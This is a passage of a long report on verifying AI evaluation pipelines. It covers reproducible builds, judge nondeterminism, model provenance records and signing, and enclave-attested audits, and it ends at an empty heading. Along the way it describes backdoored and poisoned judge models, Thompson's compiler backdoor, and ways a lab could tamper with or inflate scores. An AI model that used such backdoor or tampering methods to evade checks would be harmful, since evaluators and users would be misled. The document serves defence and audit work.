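Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that even reading all of a program's source code isn't enough. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Developers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one, and Thompson showed how a backdoor can survive this process:

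1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this change.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source.

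The source is now clean, but the compiler binary still inserts both changes whenever it compiles that source. Reviewing the source and rebuilding from it will not remove the backdoor.

Independent rebuilding solves the simpler problem of a compromised build server. Several people compile the same source with the same tools on separate machines and compare the hashes of the resulting binaries. If an attacker has tampered with one machine, the hash of its binary will differ from the others, but if everyone uses the same infected compiler, all the hashes will match.

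David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, published in 2005, addresses this with an unrelated compiler. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A, which its developers built by compiling its source with A itself. The tester compiles A's source with the unrelated compiler, T, to get a new binary, A1. A1's machine instructions differ from A's because T translates code differently, but A1 should behave as A's source specifies. The tester then compiles A's source again with A1 to produce A2. If A also behaves as its source specifies, A and A1 produce the same binary from that source, so A2 matches A exactly.

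A match shows that A corresponds to its source, unless T contains the same backdoor. A mismatch can occur without an attack, because some compilers write the date or other changing details into their output. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, has worked on reproducible builds since 2013. Many obstacles were mundane, such as packages that recorded the build date, the name of the build folder or a list of files in no fixed order. In Debian's tests, more than 90% of its packages now come out identical when rebuilt. Tails, an operating system designed for privacy, made its entire installation image reproducible in 2017, and NixOS, another version of Linux, has reported the same for its smallest installer.

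### Rebuilding the harness

The harness is the easiest part of an evaluation pipeline to rebuild because it is ordinary software. Rebuilding it mainly requires a record of everything that went into it. *Building a Reproducible Machine Learning Pipeline* (Sugimura and Hartl, 2018) lists the data, code, settings, random seeds and exact software versions. It recommends keeping the original version of a package, even if a later version fixes a bug, so that the results stay the same.

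A container recipe that fetches the latest version of a package can produce a different image when it is rebuilt. The evaluator therefore has to pin the base image and every package by hash, use fixed versions of the build tools, and replace any recorded dates with a constant. The evaluator then publishes the recipe and the hash of the finished image. A second party follows the recipe on a machine that the evaluator doesn't control and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

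If the hashes differ, the two parties have to find out why. The cause may be harmless, such as a different date in a file, or harmful, such as an extra startup file like those in the LiteLLM attacks. Hashing each part of the pipeline separately makes the cause easier to find. Sugimura and Hartl store these hashes in a configuration file, then put that file's hash in its filename so they can detect later edits.

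A rebuild would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM image of October 2026 despite its valid signature, because the release pipeline had used source from the wrong repository. But a match between a rebuild and the original image confirms only what the image contains, and proving that the evaluator used that image to produce the published score requires evidence from the machine that ran it.

### Why the same judge can give two verdicts

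Two people with identical harnesses and judge weights may still get different verdicts, because the judge's calculations can vary slightly between runs even at a temperature of zero.

Computers store most fractions as approximations and round the result of each addition, so the order of addition matters. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a computer that kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 would give 1,234, which would round back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again make no difference. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which would round to 1,240.

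In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order varies mainly because batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the unpredictable times at which a GPU's parallel processors finish, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

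*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only sum in the batch, the GPU splits it between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four such sums, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so the GPU calculates each one as ((a + b) + c) + d. The result can therefore depend on what other customers send at the same time. A different type of GPU or a new software version can also change the order.

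The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a judge's internal values for the score tokens "6" and "7" are 4.1002 and 4.1001. A rounding difference of 0.0002 is enough to put "7" ahead, which turns a fail into a pass if the pass mark is 7.

A changed token can also affect everything the judge writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared responses from a smaller model and found that most pairs matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost no tokens matched at the same position after the first difference. If a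 judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, one changed word early on can lead it to a different conclusion.

### How often verdicts change

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) provide the cleanest measurement of how batching affects model decisions. They ran five small open models on their own GPUs and had them grade harmful comments and student answers twice with the same prompts, once with the prompts batched together and once with each processed alone. The resulting numerical variation changed between 0.5% and 2.1% of the decisions.

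Some hosted judges are much less stable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each through Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Batching is a likely cause, but the experiment could not separate its effect from those of other features of the service.

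In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 as a judge to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. When she repeated the procedure on the same day, the result changed between a win, a loss and a tie on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point out of 100. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Across three runs with the same setup, the small shifts still moved the tested model from 11th place to 7th and back to 11th, out of 28.

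Reruns changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when the judge had to reason before its verdict, but only 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave the verdict alone. This is consistent with small differences growing as the judge writes more text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, however, because some of the shorter instructions also left out other steps, and the judge then declared many more ties.

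This much variation can hide tampering. If an auditor reruns an evaluation and a fifth of the outcomes differ, they can't tell whether someone altered the published verdicts. With a perfectly repeatable judge, even one mismatch would need an explanation.

### Making inference repeatable

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses about Feynman were identical. SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, soon added a deterministic mode based on the same work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

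A fixed order is slower because it prevents the GPU from choosing the fastest way to divide up each calculation. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun keeps the standard kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy entries. This works well for large jobs but wastes most of the computation when only a few requests are active.

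Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 first generates text at full speed. It then recalculates short stretches in fixed-size batches, discards everything after the first token that doesn't match, and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check.

| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Standard software | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 responses |
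| SGLang's deterministic mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | SGLang's normal mode | 24% to 36% less text per second on large jobs |
| Batch-invariant kernels, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Standard kernels | Up to 74% less text per second |
| CoRun | Batch-invariant kernels | 15% to 324% more text per second |
| LLM-42, with every request repeatable | SGLang's deterministic mode | Faster in seven of eight tests, 6% slower in the other |

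The slowdown from deterministic inference matters less for evaluation than for a live chatbot, because nobody is waiting for each verdict. An evaluator with a few thousand items could process them one at a time. But the evaluator must control the server, so users of a hosted judge depend on its provider to offer a deterministic mode.

Most of these methods also require the same hardware and software each time, which is a problem for a second party with a different GPU. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, or about three problems. With a 32-bit format the variation almost disappeared, but the weights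 needed twice as much memory.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) introduces ReproFuse, which aims for identical results on different types of GPU. ReproFuse uses batch-invariant kernels and restricts all arithmetic to one standard operation, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds once at the end.

Repeatability doesn't make a judge more accurate. A deterministic judge gives the same answer every time, even on a nearly tied comparison. In Yorke's experiment, the verdict changed on a rerun for 43.4% of tied prompts, compared with about 5% of prompts where the judge had a strong preference. Deterministic inference removes this sign that a verdict was close, so evaluators have to identify close verdicts in other ways, such as rewording the instructions.

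### Rerunning the training

A judge's weights are much harder to rebuild than its harness. Training involves the same kinds of sums as inference, but each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so rounding differences accumulate. Two honest developers can follow the same recipe on different hardware and get different weights, so a mismatch between their hashes would not be evidence of tampering.

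*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. Its developers made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines, and used a software library, RepOps, that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. They released the training data, the code and a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from every 100 steps. Someone with a consumer GPU can start from one checkpoint, rerun the next 100 steps and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The main disadvantage is that the model's core matrix multiplications ran several times slower than with standard software. RepOps is also proprietary, so people checking the model may have to trust code they can't inspect.

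Checkpoints make it possible to check part of a training run without repeating all of it. If someone tampered with a share f of the segments between checkpoints, rerunning n random segments finds at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1%, rerunning 100 segments finds the tampering 63% of the time, and rerunning 300 finds it 95% of the time. But if the attacker changed only one segment in 10,000, 300 reruns have a 3% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a developer who ignored the declared recipe, but likely to miss a few extra documents slipped into a few steps. Many people can share a complete check, because each segment starts from a published checkpoint and they can rerun the segments in any order.

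A customer who pays one company to train a model can hire a second to do the same job. *Verde* (2025), the paper that introduced RepOps, describes a way to settle disputes between them. Both companies save checkpoints and publish their hashes. If their final results differ, they use the hashes to find where the runs diverged, and a referee reruns only that small part to see which company made the error. This at least doubles the total computation, although *Verde* reports an overall increase of less than tenfold. The method works only if at least one of the companies is honest.

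*OVIG* (2026) argues that exact reruns are difficult to use in practice because the techniques that make training fast also change the order of calculations. It proposes checking gradients instead, which determine how each training step changes the weights. An approximate check like this suits existing training systems better, but any tolerance for unintentional differences may also allow a small deliberate change.

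### A definition for AI models

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes a formal definition of reproducible builds for AI models. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code too. Hatta argues that this isn't enough for AI, because publishing a model's training code doesn't let anyone confirm where its weights came from. He sets out seven requirements:

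1. The developer lists every input, including the exact training data, random seeds and software versions.
2. The same inputs produce the same weights or, where that isn't feasible, weights within a stated tolerance.
3. The developer declares the hardware and tools, or supplies software that removes their effect on the results.
4. Independent organisations rebuild models and publish the hashes.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change.
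6. The system remains reproducible after those changes.
7. The cost is low enough for developers to comply.

The requirements for self-modifying systems reflect Hatta's interest in more advanced future AI, and he presents the sixth requirement as a research goal that no existing design is known to meet. The first four could apply to a judge model today.

The main objection is that large developers can't meet even these four. Repeating the training of the largest models would be extremely expensive, and Hatta accepts that requiring it is currently unrealistic for most organisations. Developers also keep much of their training data secret, and they can't legally share some of it because it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information about the data to build a substantially equivalent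 system. Such a system would have different weights, so nobody could use it for a hash comparison.

Hatta proposes limiting the cost by starting with small, specialised models and letting outsiders rerun only parts of the training. Secret data are a harder problem. A developer can publish a hash of the dataset, which would expose any later substitution but would not show what the dataset contains. An auditor with confidential access could check the data against that hash and rerun selected segments, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

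Judge models and safety classifiers are easier to reproduce than most models because their developers usually fine-tune an existing model, and rerunning the fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating the original training. If the resulting weights match the developer's, the evaluator knows that the declared examples and base model produced them, but still doesn't know how the base model was made.

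### Poisoned inputs

Rebuilding a model from poisoned data recreates the same backdoor. BadJudge reports experiments on poisoned judges. An exact rerun from the declared data would have exposed an attacker who secretly altered the finished weights, but not poisoned web text or a malicious annotator's scores, because these were part of the training data.

One of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors comes entirely from tampering with the random numbers used in training, so a rerun with the same numbers will also reproduce the backdoor. To prevent this, the developer could generate the numbers from a public seed that nobody involved in the training can choose or predict.

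An exact rebuild still helps if someone later discovers a backdoor, because investigators then know exactly which data and code produced the model. They can remove suspicious examples, repeat the training and see whether the backdoor disappears. They can also look for other models trained on the same data, if those models' developers recorded what they used.

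## Provenance records and signatures for models

Rebuilding a judge model or tracing a backdoor in it requires a provenance record of what went into the model. The record should also cover how the evaluator runs the judge, including its prompt and settings.

### A record for one judge

The table shows a record for an invented judge, Tern-Judge 2, with shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can find out |
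|---|---|---|
| Weights | Four files, list of hashes 7c1e… | Is this the judge that produced last month's scores? |
| Base model | Tern-8B, hash 51d0… | Whose backdoors could it have inherited? |
| Fine-tuning data | 42,000 graded answers, hash a90b…; GPT-4o wrote 30,000 of them | Which systems might it favour? |
| Training code | Version 3f2c…, random seed 17 | Could someone repeat the fine-tuning? |
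| Quantization | 4-bit; converter version, compiler settings and recipe; calibration file e4d8… | Does the compressed file match the original weights? |
| Prompt | Hash of the instructions and chat template, 88b2… | Has anyone edited the instructions? |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, at most 512 tokens | Could a setting explain a changed verdict? |
| Harness version | Container image d63a… | Which code turned the reply into a score? |
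| Canary suite results | 200 items, hash 0b7f…; FN 0.08, FP 0.05 | How accurate was the judge on known items? |
| Signer and date | Evaluation team, 3 November 2026 | Who is responsible for this record, and how old is it? |

Two organisations would normally have to fill in this record. The judge's supplier has the information for the first five fields, while the evaluator chooses the prompt and settings and runs the canary suite. Each can sign its own part. If the evaluator's part includes a hash of the supplier's, nobody can later replace the supplier's part unnoticed.

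The record should list every file that the judge loads. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), many projects sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and configuration files unsigned because people often edit them. Those signatures wouldn't expose an altered chat template. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before use would expose the change.

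### From file hashes to a check before loading

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that sits beside the model, so the signer doesn't have to repackage anything. With a public log added, the process has four steps:

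1. **Hash the files.** The signer's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and puts the filenames and hashes in a list.
2. **Sign the list.** One signature covers the whole list, so a change to any file or any entry makes the check fail.
3. **Log the signature.** The signer records it in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones.
4. **Check before loading.** The user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares them with the list, verifies the signature, and confirms that it came from the expected signer.

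The identity check in the last step is essential because anyone can validly sign a model in their own name. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, points out that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Some of the others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that a familiar name doesn't prove a model is authentic.

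OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a public service, for steps 2 and 3. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. The signer uses the key once and discards it, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Watching the log would not have prevented the signed malicious LiteLLM release, because an attacker who controls the real release pipeline produces log entries that look normal.

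Hashing a large model to check it need not slow delivery much. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured delivery times for model files of 2 to 140 GB. Hashing the files in a separate pass after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, while hashing them during the download added less than 0.1%. Either way, someone with access to the machine could still change the files after the check.

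### Statements, build levels and bills of materials

A model signature shows who approved a set of files, but not how the signer made them. An in-toto statement can add that information. It contains a file's hash, a type of claim, and the claim itself, for example that the file is a 4-bit version of the one with hash 7c1e…. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signer puts the statement in a signed envelope, and Sigstore bundles the envelope with the certificate or key needed to check it.

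SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses in-toto statements to record how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), such a record includes who ran the build, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of every dependency. SLSA's build levels indicate how hard the record is to forge. At level 1 a record exists, but whoever runs the build could put anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service writes and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the code it is building.

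Even a genuine build record helps only users who know what it should contain. The build records for the malicious LiteLLM image listed the wrong repository, so a user who required the correct repository would have rejected the image. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists SLSA's three ways to set this expectation: accept the first release and flag later changes, rely on a statement from the producer, or keep the expected values with the source code.

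A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main standards for software, now also cover AI models. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with 92 participants considered 103 possible fields for SPDX and adopted 36, including fields for a model's training data, limitations and licences. The group made only five fields compulsory for models and six for datasets, to encourage developers to use the standard. A valid bill of materials can therefore omit much of what an evaluator needs.

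### The signed file and the file that runs

Developers usually sign a model's full-precision weights, but many people run a quantized version that someone else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models locally. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available. But none recorded the software environment that produced the quantized file, so a third party could not repeat the conversion from the record alone.

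Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced one. They then supplied the missing recipe, which specifies how many bits each part of the model gets, and a missing compiler setting, which determines whether the computer rounds between a multiplication and the addition that follows. With both, they reproduced seven files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

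The calibration file, which the converter uses to identify the most important weights, was harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. Using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the original file and record its hash, but none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the record to link that hash to the quantized model.

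### Adoption and official guidance in 2026

More organisations sign models than check the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle has been working with OpenSSF to sign models when developers upload them. But OpenSSF describes automatic checks in PyTorch and similar software as a future possibility. Kliukovkin found that checking a model's signature when a server loads it still takes manual work, and has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for serving models. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

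OpenSSF's current format also allows only one claim per signature file, so a model with a long history would need dozens of files. The next major version should combine them. Maruseac's example of a claim is that one model is a quantized version of another.

Provenance records for models are sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named a training dataset. Popular models list datasets more often. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and about 39% of these listed a dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but only 20% for the section on training, evaluation and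 limitations. The tool counts filled-in fields and does not check whether the entries are true.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance describes a bill of materials alone as "not sufficient", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It recommends linking the bill to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In July the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries replaced the 2021 US minimum elements for a software bill of materials. The new version explicitly covers AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

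The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The summary describes the data in broad terms, so an evaluator couldn't use it to repeat the training or check a hash.

### A gate that asks for evidence

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes enforcing such records with an automatic gate, which examines two sets of claims before an organisation trains or deploys a model. Training claims are recorded in signed in-toto statements tied to the model's hash, and cover the data, code, settings and software used to produce it. Release claims are recorded in a CycloneDX bill of materials, and cover details such as the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, and the results of security scans.

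The gate verifies whatever signatures exist, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when it loads, the gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. The organisation can also load the model in an isolated test environment, and the gate can block the model if it tries to contact an outside server.

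This is only a design, and Tan and colleagues report no results. They plan to test it against malicious packages, malicious model files and backdoored models, and to measure delays and false alarms. The gate could quarantine too many models. If it required every model to name its training dataset, about 93% of the models in the *Permissive-Washing* survey would fail. Staff would then have to examine most models by hand or weaken the gate by granting exceptions. A gate for judge models alone would be more practical, because an evaluator uses only a few and can ask their suppliers for records.

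### Why a judge's relatives matter

Lineage can affect scores even if nobody has tampered with anything. Developers often train a new model on text written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a close relative later judges the new model, it may favour answers that share its own style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students on two standard sets of questions.

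Suppose student A learned from GPT-4o and student B from Gemini. GPT-4o prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers A in 40%. A's average win rate is 50%, and its 60% from GPT-4o is a fifth higher. The same calculation for B also gives a fifth, so the preference leakage score, which is the mean of the two, is 20%. The score would be zero if both judges had preferred A equally often.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
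|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but both pairs with a large effect include Gemini, and three teachers are too few to show how common the bias is. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

A second test used human verdicts and is better evidence of a real bias. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. It wrongly preferred the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this bias, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

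Leakage also depended on how closely the judge and teacher were related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when different models from the same series did the judging, and to 2.8% with older series. When the teacher had been trained on the judge's output, the score was still between 19% and 22%. An evaluator who checked only the student's immediate teacher would miss that relationship.

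The bias also grew as the teacher's text made up more of the training data, with no clear safe level. The record should therefore include which model wrote the training data and how much of it. In the earlier error formula, FP is higher for models related to the judge, so calibrating the judge on unrelated systems won't correct their scores.

### Inferring ancestry without a record

If a developer won't say where a model came from, the model's text may give some indication. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to sort answers from the three student models by teacher model. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The large models recognised their own students' answers only 30% to 53% of the time, so a judge can't be relied on to tell whether it is related to a system.

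A 17.6% error rate is high for a single answer, but an evaluator usually has many answers. If the errors were independent and equally common for all three teachers, a majority vote over nine answers would be right about 99% of the time. In practice, errors may cluster on certain kinds of questions.

The larger limitation is that the classifier had examples from all three students and chose among them, so it would assign a student of some fourth model to one of the three. Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for unrelated models and didn't test students with several teachers. The classifier's verdict is a reason to ask the developer questions or try a second judge, but it is too weak to prove a relationship.

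Open weights let evaluators check more directly whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to its base model's than to those of a model trained separately. Comparing weights can't show whether a model was trained on another model's text, because the two models needn't share any weights.

### False records, unsound models and closed models

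The most basic objection is that a signer can sign something false, knowingly or not. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured a similar problem in a system of AI agents. One step extracted a list of requirements, software signed the list, and other agents acted on it. When the researchers planted a misleading line in the material before the signing step, the rate of unsafe outcomes with gpt-oss-20b rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 unsafe cases, the list was corrupted but had a valid signature.

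One remedy is to have the training system write the record automatically, as SLSA's higher levels require for software builds, so that a developer has less opportunity to alter it. Another is to rebuild the model independently. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest company can sign a quantized model that has a backdoor as easily as one that doesn't, so the user has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. This check fails if the original weights are malicious, so the evaluator should run the canary suite on the quantized file that will do the judging.

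A signature doesn't show that a model is sound. A poisoned judge like those in BadJudge could still have a complete, truthful and signed record. But if someone later discovers the poisoning, the record helps an evaluator find related judges and withdraw the scores that depend on them. Maruseac suggests automating that search with GUAC, an OpenSSF project that combines signed records to show which models a bad dataset has affected.

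Developers of closed models often disclose too little to fill in half of the example record. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, scored how much developers disclosed about 39 models. The 18 models from signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 45.1% on training and data, and the rest averaged 51.2%. Most signatories in the sample sell access through APIs, while other developers more often release weights, which may explain the difference.

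An evaluator who uses a closed judge can record its dated model name, the prompt, the settings, the canary results and every verdict. To reduce the risk of preference leakage, they can add a judge from another model family and see whether the ranking changes. The provider could publish a hash of the weights, which would reveal nothing about them. But customers can't hash a file they never receive, so they would need evidence from the provider's hardware that its servers had loaded those weights.

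## Proving which model and which verifier were run

Suppose an evaluator publishes a score, a signed judge model and a harness that anyone can rebuild. An outsider can check every file but must still trust the evaluator's claim that these files produced the score. The evaluator could have used another judge, or tested a stronger model than the one customers get. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* describes how a lab could secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures.

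Better evidence has to come from the run itself. Special hardware can sign a statement of what it ran, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a reply, or someone else can repeat part of the run.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's operating system can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using an enclave for an AI system that grades grant applications, and so acts as a judge model.

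When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software loaded into the enclave. A remote user can then request an attestation, which contains the measurement and a signature from a key that should never leave the chip. The user verifies the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with the expected one. If the enclave's software is public and has a reproducible build, the user can rebuild it to compute the expected measurement.

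This proves only which software the enclave loaded. To cover an evaluation, that software must also hash the model, the test items and the result, and add those hashes to the statement the hardware signs.

### How an attested audit works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide the test items so that the provider can't prepare for them.

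1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test items and the audit code, which includes the verifier.
2. An enclave starts from public software, creates a new pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation that contains its public key. The provider and the auditor both check this attestation before they send anything.
3. The provider uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the code and test items, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
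4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which stops either of them from interfering with the enclave's own software. The audit code outputs a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and test items to the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The provider never sees the test items, the auditor never sees the weights, and the company that owns the machine sees neither. Everyone else sees the hashes and the score.

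The provider later serves the model from another enclave, which downloads the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights the provider loads, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the statement. A user checks this enclave's attestation and sends it an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply. If the reply is harmful, the user can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

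The protocol also lets a provider audit a quantized version of a model and deploy the original. An enclave quantizes the model and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes. That proves where the quantized model came from, but the two versions could still behave differently.

### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on CPUs instead of GPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (real user messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

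| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The attested scores agree with the ordinary ones. With 500 questions, the standard error on MMLU is about two percentage points, so the 1.2-point difference between the two four-core runs could easily be noise. The GPU's higher accuracy is less likely to be noise. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the 16-bit weights and a longer context, so the gap is partly a result of fitting the model into the enclave.

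The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, and most of the delay came from running without a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

Enclaves that include a GPU add much less overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests on NVIDIA's H100 in which the enclave reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. However, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting about verifying AI development, current enclaves are still generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale, because the models' weights take up several terabytes.

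### What an attested score means

An attested score shows that this code graded this model on these items and produced this result, but not that the verifier was right. An enclave that loads a poisoned judge will still sign the inflated score. The auditor could include a canary suite in the same run, so that the signed result also covers the judge's error rates on items whose correct grades are known.

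Outsiders also can't tell from a hash whether private test items are any good, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator on that.

A genuine score could still be the best of several attempts. Repeated runs usually give different scores, and whoever controls the machine could shut down an enclave before it publishes a poor one. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only block the service. If the log recorded the start of every run as well as its result, readers could at least see how many runs had no result.

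### Cryptographic proofs of inference

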